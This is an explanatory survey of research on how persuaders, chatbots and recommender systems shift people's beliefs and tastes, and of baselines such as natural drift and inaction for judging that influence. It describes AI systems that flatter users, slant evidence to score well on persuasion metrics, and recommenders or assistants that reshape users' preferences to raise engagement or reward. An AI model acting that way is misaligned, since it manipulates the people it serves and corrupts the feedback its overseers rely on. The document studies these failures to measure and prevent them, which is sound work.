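The test cannot distinguish the judge from someone who has heard an impartial witness. She updates perfectly on the evidence, even though the prosecutor designed it to get innocent people convicted. Augenblick and Rabin also point out that the test cannot detect an error in any single move from 0.5, because the movement always equals the reduction in uncertainty. A wrong prior can also make correct reasoning look faulty. If 60 percent of defendants really were guilty, the judge's movement would be 0.05 and her uncertainty would fall by 0.02, even though she had applied Bayes' rule correctly.

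A flattering chatbot can also pass the movement test. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, model a user who tells a chatbot one of her hypotheses, chosen with probability proportional to how likely she thinks it is. The chatbot then generates examples as if that hypothesis were true. Batista and Griffiths prove that her expected belief after the reply is the same as her belief before it. The movement test relies only on this property, so the chatbot would pass even as she grew more and more certain, over many rounds, of a hypothesis it never checked against the world. The test would detect the error only if she later learned the truth and her belief jumped.

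To test the effect in people, Batista and Griffiths asked 557 participants to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, with an AI chatbot supplying further examples over three rounds. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Of the participants who saw random sequences that fitted the rule, 29.5 percent found it, compared with 5.9 percent of those who talked to an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot. The experimenters could build the random-sequence baseline only because they had written the rule themselves.

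### Receivers who do not follow Bayes' rule

Real people depart systematically from Bayes' rule. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. A persuader who knows this may do better with many weak pieces of evidence than with one strong piece. The beliefs such receivers end up with can be compared with their prior, to measure how far the evidence moved them, and with the correct posterior, to measure how badly they misjudged it.

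A receiver can be better off departing from the Bayesian ideal. In *Frequentist Persuasion* (2025), the judge assesses the prosecutor's credibility from a sample of past cases. The prosecutor lies least, and the judge's welfare is highest, when that sample has a particular finite size. A fully Bayesian judge, who knows his strategy exactly, reaches the correct verdict 70 percent of the time, the same as if she had ignored him.

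Joshua Schwartzstein and Adi Sunderam, in *Using Models to Persuade* (2021), study a persuader who only interprets evidence the receiver has already seen. The receiver adopts the proposed interpretation if it makes that evidence more likely than her own does. Suppose the defendant looks nervous in court. The judge assumes that half of guilty defendants and half of innocent ones do, so her belief that he is guilty stays at 0.3. The prosecutor says that the guilty are always nervous, while only three in seven innocent people are. The chance of seeing a nervous defendant is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6 on the prosecutor's account and 0.5 on hers. She accepts the prosecutor's account, her belief rises to 0.5, and she convicts. Had the defendant been calm, the prosecutor could have said that the guilty are practised liars who always stay calm, and she would have convicted for the same reason.

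The prosecutor now wins every case, up from a maximum of 60 percent with a Bayesian judge, and the judge's average belief has gone from 0.3 to 0.5. The movement test would catch this, because her belief has moved while her uncertainty has risen from 0.21 to 0.25, when it should have fallen. The prosecutor still can't make her certain of guilt. To do that, his interpretation would have to hold that innocent people never look nervous. It would then put the probability of seeing a nervous defendant at 0.3 at most, so she would keep her own interpretation. A defence lawyer could also reply that innocent people are always terrified and the guilty never are. That interpretation raises the probability to 0.7, so it fits better than the prosecutor's. How far the judge's belief moves therefore depends on who else offers her an interpretation of the same facts.

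### Bayes' rule as a yardstick for language models

Researchers have begun to apply the same tools to AI systems that persuade people or give in to their users. Cheng and You score a language model by how much more its listener favours the desired position than the listener would on the prior alone. DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time, scored well, and a small model improved markedly when they trained it on the score. The listeners were also language models, although 45 people checked a sample of the conversations and judged most of the changes of mind reasonable. In the prosecutor's case, however, a model would score 30 points for revealing the whole truth and 60 for slanting the evidence, so a model that learned to maximize the score would learn to slant the evidence.

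Simulated listeners do not always follow Bayes' rule either. According to *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), language models playing the judge convicted much less often when weak evidence followed strong evidence, although independent pieces of evidence should have the same combined effect in any order. Telling the models to follow Bayes' rule did not remove the deviations.

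It is hard to tell whether a model is flattering a user, because the user's opinion is itself evidence. If she says "I think this negotiation will fail" and the model moves towards her view, it may be flattering her or learning from what she said. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, separate the two by asking a model for a probability under three conditions: with no opinion mentioned, with the opinion attributed to some named person, and with the same opinion attributed to the user. The shift towards the named person's opinion reflects its value as evidence, so only the extra shift for the user counts as flattery.

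The choice of baseline greatly changes how the two models compare. Shifts here are in log-odds. GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, moved by 0.40 in total between no opinion and the user's opinion, but 0.32 of that had already appeared when the opinion was a named person's, which leaves 0.08 for flattery. The small model Llama 3.2 3B moved by 0.55 in total, but it moved slightly away from the named person's opinion, so its flattery came to 0.62. The two models look fairly similar against the no-opinion baseline, but Llama flatters about eight times as much as GPT-4o mini when the baseline is the other person's opinion.

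Atwell and colleagues also compute what each model should have concluded by Bayes' rule from its own stated prior and its own estimates of the evidence. This doesn't require a known correct answer, so they can apply it to moral judgments. But it tests only whether the model's probabilities are consistent with one another, so a model with a bizarre prior can pass. They found that flattery sometimes brought a model closer to its own Bayesian answer. This happened when the model had been too slow to react to the evidence and the user's opinion pushed it in the right direction. They regard this as being right for the wrong reason.

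*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) accepts Bayes' rule as the standard for whether an update is warranted, but notes that the quantities it requires are usually unknown in ordinary conversation. A chatbot, for example, rarely knows how likely a user is to be right about her own medication. The paper also found that reducing flattery without first deciding how much weight a user's claims deserve makes models less responsive to the rest of the conversation, including corrections they should accept.

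## A recommender judged against natural preference shifts

Bayes' rule specifies how far a belief should move when new evidence arrives, but there is no accepted equivalent for tastes. Recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos, posts or articles a person sees, can change people's tastes. In 2022 Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proposed a way to estimate such changes before a company deploys a new recommender. Their paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compares the tastes the recommender would produce with those users would develop "naturally", and treats a large gap as a warning. The researchers called the method a first step and tested it only on simulated users.

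### Why changing tastes pays

A short-sighted recommender shows whatever the user is most likely to engage with next. YouTube, Meta and other companies have also worked on recommenders that maximize engagement over a longer period. Engineers usually train these by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. The reward is typically clicks or viewing time, and it is the same whether the recommender served the user's existing tastes or changed them.

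A recommender can increase engagement by changing users' tastes, because some tastes are easier to satisfy. A platform may have more videos for one taste than for another, and a user with a strong taste may engage more than a user with a mild one. Suppose Ana has mild, varied tastes, and each item a recommender shows her scores 0.5 on average for engagement. Five crime stories would score only 0.2 each, but they would turn her into a crime enthusiast, and every later item would score 0.8. A recommender trained to look one item ahead would never show her the first crime story. One trained on the total over 100 items would, because 5 × 0.2 + 95 × 0.8 = 77, while serving her present tastes would total 50. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it. A recommender trained to look one item ahead can change tastes too, but only as a by-product. According to Carroll and colleagues,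 nobody had yet measured by 2022 how much manipulation of this kind happens in practice.

### Predicting tastes from clicks

The simulation represents each user's tastes and each item as an angle between 0 and 360 degrees. A user's engagement with an item is the cosine of the difference between their angles, so it is 1 when the angles are the same, 0 when they are 90 degrees apart and −1 when they are 180 degrees apart.

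A platform can observe clicks but not tastes, so Carroll and colleagues start by assuming a formula for how people choose. The probability that a user picks an item is proportional to the item's share of what the recommender shows her, multiplied by e^(β × engagement). The higher β is, the more reliably she picks what suits her. A neural network takes her history of items seen and chosen as input and estimates her tastes. The formula uses this estimate to predict her next choice, and training adjusts the network until the predictions match users' actual choices.

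A company can then test a new recommender on the network instead of on real users. The recommender offers some items, the network predicts what the user would pick, and both the items and the predicted choice go into her history before the next round. Averaging many such runs gives an estimate of where her tastes would end up.

Carroll and colleagues also train two more networks to allow for the influence of earlier recommenders. The second network uses a user's later choices to estimate her tastes when she joined, and the third simulates her from that point under a different recommender. A company with a long record of Ana's clicks could estimate what she would like today if she had used the new system from her first day. These estimates were generally somewhat less accurate than the others. One likely reason is that the networks recover only an approximation of her early tastes and nothing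 else about her early state of mind.

### Safe shifts

Carroll and colleagues don't try to define a good change of taste. They list a few *safe shifts*, changes that they trust not to be particularly harmful, and flag any recommender whose effects differ greatly from these. One safe shift is no change at all, which is the starting-point baseline. The other is the *natural preference shift*, meaning the change a user would undergo without interference from the system. They define the distance between the actual shift and a safe one as

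D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · sₜ]

Here xₜ is the item the user picks at step t, uₜ is her tastes at that step under the recommender, sₜ is her tastes under the safe shift, and E is the average over possible runs. Each product is an engagement score, so D adds up how much more she engages with her choices than she would have with the safe tastes. If she picks an item at 270 degrees and her tastes are also at 270, her engagement is 1. With safe tastes at 130 degrees it would have been −0.77, so this step adds 1.77 to D.

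D is large when a recommender's content appeals mainly to tastes that the recommender produced. Despite its name, it does not measure how far apart the two sets of tastes are. Suppose she picks an item at 100 degrees when her tastes are at 70 and the safe tastes are at 130. The tastes are 60 degrees apart, but engagement is 0.87 either way, so the step adds nothing to D. D can be negative if the item would have suited the safe tastes better.

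Engineers can use the same formula as a penalty during training by subtracting from the engagement reward a multiple of D for each safe shift. If each multiple is one third, the result is the average of three scores for the same items, calculated with the user's current, initial and natural tastes. Carroll and colleagues gave the three scores equal weight.

### Three meanings of "natural"

Carroll and colleagues use "natural" for three different counterfactuals. They first ask how tastes would evolve if the user were "omniscient" and had full control over the process, with access to all content and the ability to take it in. They also describe natural shifts as what would happen without the recommender. Because nobody can collect data from all-knowing users, they compute natural shifts with a recommender that shows random items, which they regard as an approximation to "not having a recommender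 system at all".

An invented example shows how far these can differ. Carroll and colleagues' slides illustrate a taste with a line from dry journalism to sensational news. Suppose dry is 0, sensational is 100, and Ana is at 75 after a year with the recommender.

| Meaning of "natural" | Ana's taste | Influence (75 minus the baseline) |
|---|---|---|
| She knows all the content and has full control | 30 | +45 |
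| There is no recommender | 45 | +30 |
| A recommender shows her random items | 55 | +20 |

The all-knowing Ana has read everything on offer and found most of the sensational stories disappointing. This version of Ana resembles the idealized-reflection baseline and raises Sobel's and Rosati's doubts about whether one mind could take in so much. Ana without a recommender, who reads the local paper and whatever her friends mention, is a no-interaction baseline. The random feed gives her a fair sample of the platform's catalogue, which is mostly sensational because earlier recommenders rewarded people for posting such stories. The +20 is the effect of this recommender compared with a random one.

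A random feed is a poor stand-in for having no recommender, because few people would put up with a random feed. In *Proactive Recommendation with Iterative Preference Guidance* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2024), simulated users accepted about 56 percent of an ordinary recommender's items but only 11 percent of random ones. Real people would probably close the app, and whatever they did instead would affect their tastes. Users in the 2022 simulation cannot leave, because they have to pick something in every round. Carroll and colleagues mention that an option to pick nothing would fix this. They also spread the content evenly around the circle, so their random feed favours no particular taste, unlike one drawn from the catalogue on Ana's platform. Experiments on real feeds often use a chronological feed instead, which is yet another baseline.

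### From 130 degrees to 270

The simulated users begin with tastes near 130 degrees and gradually adopt tastes that they expect their feed to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues adapted this rule from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. They also made users more predictable near two points, raising β to a peak of 1 at 80 degrees and 4 at 270. Both points attract users, but a recommender can get far more engagement from users at 270. By the choice formula, a user who sees an even mixture of content would average about 0.45 engagement per item at 80 degrees and 0.86 at 270.

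With a random feed, users drifted towards 80 degrees, the nearer point. The recommender trained with reinforcement learning drove them to 270 degrees, and the short-sighted recommender pushed them in the same direction, but less strongly. The table gives average total scores over 1,000 runs. Subtracting the second or third score from the first gives the distance D from the corresponding safe shift.

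| Recommender | Engagement with current tastes | Score by initial tastes | Score by natural tastes | D from initial | D from natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 7.57 | 8.58 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 2.59 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | −0.93 | 0.71 |

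Without the penalty, reinforcement learning got the most engagement, but its content scored about zero by the tastes users started with and below zero by the tastes they would have developed with a random feed. The penalty raised both scores well above zero but reduced engagement by 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues call that loss slight, though a company that sells advertising might disagree. The −0.93 means that users would have engaged more with the penalized recommender's choices if their tastes had never changed.

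Carroll and colleagues add up the three scores as a rough proxy for value to the user. The penalized system's total is 16.05, compared with 6.33 for unpenalized reinforcement learning. But they trained the penalized system to maximize this total, so its higher score shows that the training worked, not that users were better off. Nothing in the simulation makes 80 degrees better than 270. If a random feed had moved users to 270, the natural-shift term would have rewarded the recommender for moving them there.

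All these figures rely on the true rules by which the simulated users change, which no company would know for real users. When Carroll and colleagues used their trained networks instead, the ranking of the systems stayed the same but the errors were large. For unpenalized reinforcement learning, the networks estimated a score of 2.05 by natural tastes, but the true score was −1.09. A company relying on the estimate would have known that this system was worse than the penalized one, but not that users with natural tastes would have disliked its choices. A real company's estimates might be even worse, because half of the networks' training data came from a recommender that showed the even mixture 80 percent of the time, and few platforms have much data on users with nearly random feeds.

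### What clicks leave out

Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which the incentive to change tastes would lead a reinforcement learning recommender to do so, and they say that not every real platform will be like this. Their estimates of users' tastes also depend on the choice formula, since different tastes can produce the same clicks. If Ana starts clicking on fewer crime stories, she may like them less, or she may be choosing more carelessly. When the researchers deliberately gave the network a wrong β, it still estimated tastes nearly as well as a method given the rule by which users' tastes changed, but larger errors in β made the results worse.

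The tastes in the model only predict the next click, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this does not capture long-term preferences. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, think the problem affects the whole field. They argue that research on recommenders has no coherent account of how preferences, choices and welfare are related, and they question whether the systems gather genuine information about what is good for users. If they are right, a recommender could match Ana's natural clicking habits perfectly and its designers would still learn little about whether she is better off.

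The penalty also applies to harmless changes. If a recommender introduces Ana to cello music and she grows to love it, her tastes have moved away from both her initial ones and those a random feed would have given her. Carroll and colleagues accept this for the sake of caution. That tradeoff is reasonable if a flag only prompts someone to investigate, but much less so during training, when the penalty steers the recommender away from the cello before anyone can ask Ana about it.

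### Simulated users since 2022

*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) divides models of changing tastes into those that borrow existing theories and those that learn from data, and it places Carroll and colleagues' work in the second group. Several later papers also simulate changing tastes but measure from other baselines. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) gives each user a fixed "inherent" profile and lets her reject the recommendations and find something elsewhere, including harmful content that the recommender never shows. This is closer to how real people act when they dislike their feeds. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), users ignore some recommendations to protect their "innate preferences". The model relies on a psychological theory that people return to a baseline opinion after a temporary change.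 If that holds, measuring influence from a user's starting point or from natural drift gives nearly the same result over a long enough period. But "innate" seems too strong, because earlier influences helped to form these tastes.

Bi and colleagues cite the 2022 paper but pursue the opposite goal. To counter filter bubbles, their system picks a target item and chooses recommendations that raise the user's interest in it. They measure success as the change from the user's initial interest. Over 20 rounds, interest in the target rose by 0.265, compared with 0.065 for an earlier steering system and almost no change with an ordinary recommender. Bi and colleagues count a large shift as success, although Carroll and colleagues treat a shift calculated the same way as a reason for suspicion.

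Researchers have also simulated users for purposes other than the penalty. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains recommenders on a learned user simulator. To check that the simulator responds to a change in tastes, the researchers altered users' histories, for example by turning five-star ratings into one-star ratings, and confirmed that the predicted engagement changed too. They describe the simulator as a useful proxy, not an oracle. The recommender is rewarded for the engagement that the simulator predicts, and engagement is the objective that Carroll and colleagues wanted to temper.

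Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of reference policy to the designer, and they add a limit on how fast a system may move someone's preferences as well as how far. Their measure compares expected preferences, so shifts in opposite directions can cancel. For example, a system equally likely to move Ana from 50 to 20 or to 80 would count as having no influence, because her expected preference stays at 50.

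### Removing the incentive

A designer could also leave the outcome unpenalized and instead remove the recommender's incentive to steer tastes. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) does this for a *delicate state*, a part of the world that is both subtle and manipulable. A state is subtle if it is hard to specify a reward for it, and manipulable if deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are one example, since designers may be unable to rank them or may think it unethical to try.

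Their method scores each action as if it had no effect on the delicate state. The designer chooses a default action and estimates the delicate state's "natural" distribution, meaning how that state would evolve after the default action. To score any other action, the training program uses this natural distribution for the delicate state and lets everything else respond to the action as usual. An action that would score higher only because it changes the delicate state therefore gets no extra reward.

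Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a program that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary program pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the designer treats the person's position as delicate and scores every action as if the person were still on the path, pushing doesn't raise the score, so the program takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the program takes the short path, because it has no incentive to help them.

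For a recommender, the delicate state is the user's tastes. The designer can estimate their natural version by simulating a default recommender, by assuming a rule for how tastes usually evolve, or by keeping the tastes fixed. Farquhar and colleagues tried all three, using random recommendations as the default in the simulation. Their approach is close to the penalty that Carroll and colleagues used in 2022, and *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* later put both proposals under one of the eight objectives it compares. But the 2022 penalty adds the score under natural tastes to engagement with current tastes, which Farquhar and colleagues leave out, so it keeps some reward for changing tastes.

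Beyond a single step, no experiment can measure the quantity they maximize. It combines the items Ana saw with the tastes she would have had if she had seen something else. Nobody experiences that combination, so there is no group to recruit for Holland's remedy of comparing group averages. A designer has to calculate the quantity in a simulation or make further assumptions.

A recommender with no incentive to change people's tastes may still change them as a side effect, so the method is safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but survives clumsy handling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while others try to influence them from many directions.

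The paper's own simulation, with ten types of user and ten types of article, was not stable because users grew more interested in whatever they saw. All three versions of the method slowed the change in tastes without meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. An accurate recommender keeps showing people the same topics, which strengthens their interest in those topics even if it has no incentive to do so. Random recommendations also caused some change, so a designer who uses a random feed as the natural baseline counts that change as natural.

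Farquhar and colleagues say that stability is hard to prove. In their example, the content a user would find most interesting, given her current view of the world, would also radicalize her. If Ana were that user, a recommender that scored items by her natural tastes would gain nothing by radicalizing her, but it would still show her that content.

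## Influence compared with doing nothing: eight objectives for an AI system

Farquhar and colleagues' method and the 2022 penalty both score a recommender by the tastes its users would have had without it. The same issue arises with tutoring systems and personal assistants. If an AI system can change what a person wants, which wants should it serve? Micah Carroll, the first author of the 2022 paper, and Davis Foote, Anand Siththaranjan, Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan compared eight answers in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) and found a flaw in every one.

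### A person whose reward function can change

Programs that learn by trial and error usually work within a *Markov decision process*. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the program can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The program looks for the policy with the highest total score, and the reward function stays the same throughout.

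Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them. They write R_θ for the reward function of a person in *cognitive state* θ, which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. An action can now change the person as well as the world, so the process needs the probability

P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

that action a, taken in world state s with the person in cognitive state θ, leads to s′ and θ′. In practice, engineers would learn R_θ from the feedback a person gives while in state θ. That feedback can cover steps the person would only live through later, in a different state of mind.

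The main example is Bob, who has two possible selves. At each step, an AI system can either show him conspiracy theories, which makes or keeps him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural self. The two selves score these actions very differently.

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

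Natural Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he became a conspiracy theorist. Influenced Bob wants the system always to show it to him, even if he stopped being one. No policy is best by both sets of scores.

Suppose engineers train the system to maximize the reward Bob feels at each moment, as they do with many recommenders. Doing nothing earns 10H over H steps. Showing the theories every time earns −100 for the first step, which natural Bob scores, and 100 for each later step, a total of −100 + 100(H − 1). Doing nothing earns more over two steps (20 compared with 0), but showing the theories earns more over three steps (100 compared with 30) and over ten (800 compared with 100). The system will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist whenever it plans over more than two steps.

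Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple cases with two selves and an irreversible change. If the average score per step after the change is clearly higher than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change. It may do so even when both selves object. In another of their examples, the first self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and the second scores them at 25 and 20. Over ten steps, the score for inaction totals 50, but the score for influencing the person for nine steps and then stopping totals 185, because the second self scores both options higher.

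A defender of this objective could say that if Bob's scores are right, he is better off as a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues answer that adding the scores assumes that a point means the same to both selves. Letting natural Bob increase his objection in proportion to the number of steps would not help, because influenced Bob could then increase his own scores in reply, and so on indefinitely. This is a good reason to distrust the totals, but it does not show that leaving Bob alone is right.

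### "Relative to what?"

To say that an AI system influenced someone, Carroll and colleagues write, one must answer the question "relative to what?" They answer with an *inaction policy*, written π_noop, under which the system always takes an action that does nothing. They then compare the path of a person's cognitive states under the system's policy π with the path under inaction. The policy influences the person if the two paths have different probability distributions:

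P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H₋₁ | π_noop)

This definition uses a natural-drift baseline at every step, but it shows only whether a system has influence, not how much. Because it compares whole distributions, it detects influence that Kanwal and Tran's measure misses, such as that of a system equally likely to move Ana from 50 to 20 or to 80. But it can miss influence too. Suppose that Ana, left alone, would be equally likely to end the month for the tax or against it. If a chatbot tossed a coin and persuaded her to take whichever side came up, at the pace she would have moved anyway, the distribution would not change. The chatbot would have no influence under the definition, even though it had settled her view.

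Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person, even as a side effect. For example, a system trained only to behave as randomly as possible has no aim concerning the user, but its objective still creates an incentive if the random behaviour changes her. Earlier researchers used "incentive" only when a system gains from the change itself. Carroll and colleagues chose the broader meaning partly because Farquhar and colleagues' simulated recommender kept changing users' interests after its designers removed the gain from doing so.

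### Eight ways to choose whose judgement counts

Most of the objectives differ in which self scores each step. The third column gives the result for Bob, assuming the system plans at least three steps ahead under every objective except the myopic one.

| Objective | Who scores each step | What the system does with Bob | Flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self he has at that step | Makes him a conspiracy theorist | Pays for changing people into selves that give higher scores |
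| Final reward | The self he ends with | Makes him a conspiracy theorist | Ignores every earlier self |
| Initial reward | The self he starts with | Leaves natural Bob alone, but keeps a conspiracy theorist as he is | Locks in early wants and can make later selves miserable |
| Natural-shifts reward | The selves he would have had under inaction | Leaves him alone | Gives up on improving on natural drift, and can still push people away from it |
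| Constrained real-time reward | The self he has at that step, but the path of selves must match the path under inaction | Leaves him alone | Excludes good influence and may allow little besides inaction |
| Myopic reward | His current self, looking one step ahead | Leaves natural Bob alone, but keeps a conspiracy theorist as he is | Allows influence that pays at once, and makes the system less capable |
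| Privileged reward | One self that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer's choice | Requires a value judgement, and can still move people away from the chosen self |
| ParetoUD | Every possible self, each comparing the policy with inaction | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |

Final reward creates the strongest incentive to influence people. Even with a single step, influencing Bob earns 100, because he scores the step after it has changed him. Carroll and colleagues compare this to training chatbots with human feedback. People rate a reply after reading it, so a reply that flatters them or sounds authoritative can change the judgement they use to rate it. This comparison treats each word or fragment of a word as a step. If each complete reply is one step, the same training looks more like myopic reward. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that all such comparisons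 with real training depend on strong simplifications.

A short planning horizon is not a reliable safeguard either. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, so a system that plans one step ahead will choose it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but longer horizons let a system benefit from influence that takes longer to work. It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. A recommender may pick each video separately by predicting how long the user will keep watching during the whole visit. If engineers repeatedly retrain it on the results of its own recommendations, and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up with the same policy as a system trained to plan for the whole visit.

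Under initial reward, a system can still change a person in ways they come to regret, even though it serves the wants they started with and gains nothing from changing them. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it would not make him happy, and he will pursue it only if his AI assistant encourages him. A system that serves this ambition encourages him, and he becomes a poet and hates it. Natural-shifts reward produces the same result. Left alone, Derek would stay ambitious, so the system serves his ambition and pushes him off the path he would have followed. Some readers will think a good assistant should help Derek become a poet, and Carroll and colleagues accept that their verdicts on the examples are open to dispute.

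The same objective can also keep people as they were. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) simulate people whose personal assistants model their values. At each step, a person's values move partly at random, partly towards those of their neighbours and partly towards whatever suits their circumstances. The assistant also moves them by α(M − V), where V is the person's current values, M is the assistant's model of them, and α is the strength of the assistant's pull. Because M is a running average of past values, the assistant pulls its user back towards the values they used to hold.

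Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman's values are at 0 when her circumstances change, and that values of 100 would now suit her best. Her experience closes a tenth of the remaining gap at each step, so after ten steps without an assistant she is at 65. Now suppose that, at each step, an assistant also pulls her 40 percent of the way back towards its model of her values and updates that model by a tenth of the difference. After ten steps she is at 28. Measured from her starting point, her values have moved by 28, which doesn't show that the assistant held her back. Measured against doing nothing, the assistant's influence is −37.

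Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt the strength of their influence to avoid locking people into outdated values. But their simulation assumes that each set of circumstances has a best set of values and scores people by how closely their own values match it, so a person loses points even for resisting a bad social change.

### A veto for every possible self

The last objective, ParetoUD, does not choose among the selves. It requires a policy to be *unambiguously desirable*, which means that no possible self would rather have had inaction:

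EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

Here EU_θ(π) is the expected total score of policy π under the reward function of self θ. Among the policies that pass, the system picks a *Pareto-efficient* one, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one self and at least as good for all the others. The condition for passing resembles a test that the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed for nudges, in which the person should judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it.

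Over H steps, a policy that shows Bob conspiracy theories n times on average scores 10H − 110n by natural Bob's reward function, while inaction scores 10H. Any policy with n above zero fails, regardless of the gain to influenced Bob, so the system must do nothing.

Kanwal and Tran object that the criterion would probably recommend inaction in many real situations, which makes it almost useless as a guide. They say this is because inaction leaves a person's rewards unchanged, but in the 2024 model people can change under inaction too. Inaction always passes because the test compares it with itself. Whether anything else passes depends on how much the person's possible selves disagree.

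The criterion allows influence when a person's possible selves agree enough. For example, Taylor cannot choose between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and each of Taylor's possible selves thinks staying stuck is the worst outcome, so a system that encourages either career passes. But this result depends on what would happen if the system did nothing, and the criterion permits more influence when that outcome is worse. If a human careers adviser would otherwise have steered Taylor into teaching, the future teacher would object to a system that encouraged cooking.

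It also gives a veto to selves that only the system could bring about, since Carroll and colleagues count every self that some policy could produce. If a system could turn Bob into a religious fanatic, it could help him only in ways the fanatic would also accept. A more capable system can produce more such selves, so it would generally have fewer permissible ways to help.

*Reflective endorsement*, one of the limits that Kanwal and Tran would place on influence, restricts how dissatisfied people may be with the whole process when they judge it afterwards by their final preferences. Taken alone, it has the same flaw as final reward, because Bob the conspiracy theorist would look back with satisfaction. Their separate limits on false beliefs and on the amount of preference change would have to protect him.

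### The same numbers with another story

Carroll and colleagues then apply Bob's scores to a new story. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on her sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which makes her energetic, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When tired, Diana scores inaction 10 and a nudge −100. When energetic, she scores inaction −100 and a nudge 100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she will be too tired to want it.

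Every number and probability is the same as in Bob's case, so any rule based only on the mathematics must treat the two cases alike. A rule that protects natural Bob also leaves Diana on the sofa, and one that gets Diana moving also turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Yet many people would trust natural Bob over influenced Bob and energetic Diana over tired Diana. Carroll and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to determine the right choice of self, if there is one, from the formal structure. They add that nudging Diana may be paternalistic, since perhaps she should be left in peace.

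One reply is that the model leaves out what distinguishes the two cases. Bob probably changed because the system showed him falsehoods, while Diana changed because she exercised. A richer model could record this and score the two kinds of change differently. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument partly depends on an incomplete description, but they doubt that engineers could get people to express everything relevant as scores. They also note that their reward functions cannot directly express a preference about being changed. Even with a richer model, someone would have to judge which changes are legitimate, such as deciding that falsehood matters and exercise does not, because comparison with inaction does not settle this.

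### What counts as doing nothing

The inaction policy also appears in research on side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase on its way across a room. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) subtracts a penalty from a program's reward when the program moves the world away from a baseline, and tests three baselines in small simulated grids.

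The first baseline is the world's starting state. In one grid, a sushi dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person who will eat it, while the program only has to reach a goal square. Eating the sushi would change the world irreversibly, so the program took the dish off the belt under two of the three measures of change. An assistant penalized in the same way for changes in its user's wants would have a reason to stop her from changing her mind.

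The second baseline is what the world would be like if the program had done nothing from the start, which Carroll and colleagues also use. In one example, a vase is about to fall off the belt and break, and the program earns a reward for lifting it off. Because the vase would have broken if the program had done nothing, most versions of the penalty led the program to collect the reward and then put the vase back. Similarly, a tutoring system might gain from making a pupil forget everything after the exam. Carroll and colleagues' constrained objective avoids this by ruling out the teaching.

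The third baseline, *stepwise inaction*, compares the current state with what would have happened if the program had done nothing instead of taking its last action. To catch delayed effects, Krakovna and colleagues also simulate what would follow if the program did nothing from then on. This baseline avoided both failures, and later researchers still use it, for example in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025). But Krakovna and colleagues point out that if a program is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment means a crash, so the program would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway.

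A companion chatbot can be in the same position as the driver. Suppose a lonely man has talked to one every evening for a year. If it stopped replying tonight, he would be distressed, so almost any reply looks harmless by comparison, including one that makes him more dependent. Compared with his never having met the chatbot, the same reply may add to the harm. The stepwise baseline can still penalize the early conversations that created the dependence, but only if the designer can predict how he would have fared without them. Krakovna and colleagues calculated the effects of inaction using a perfect model of their grids, which no designer has for a person.

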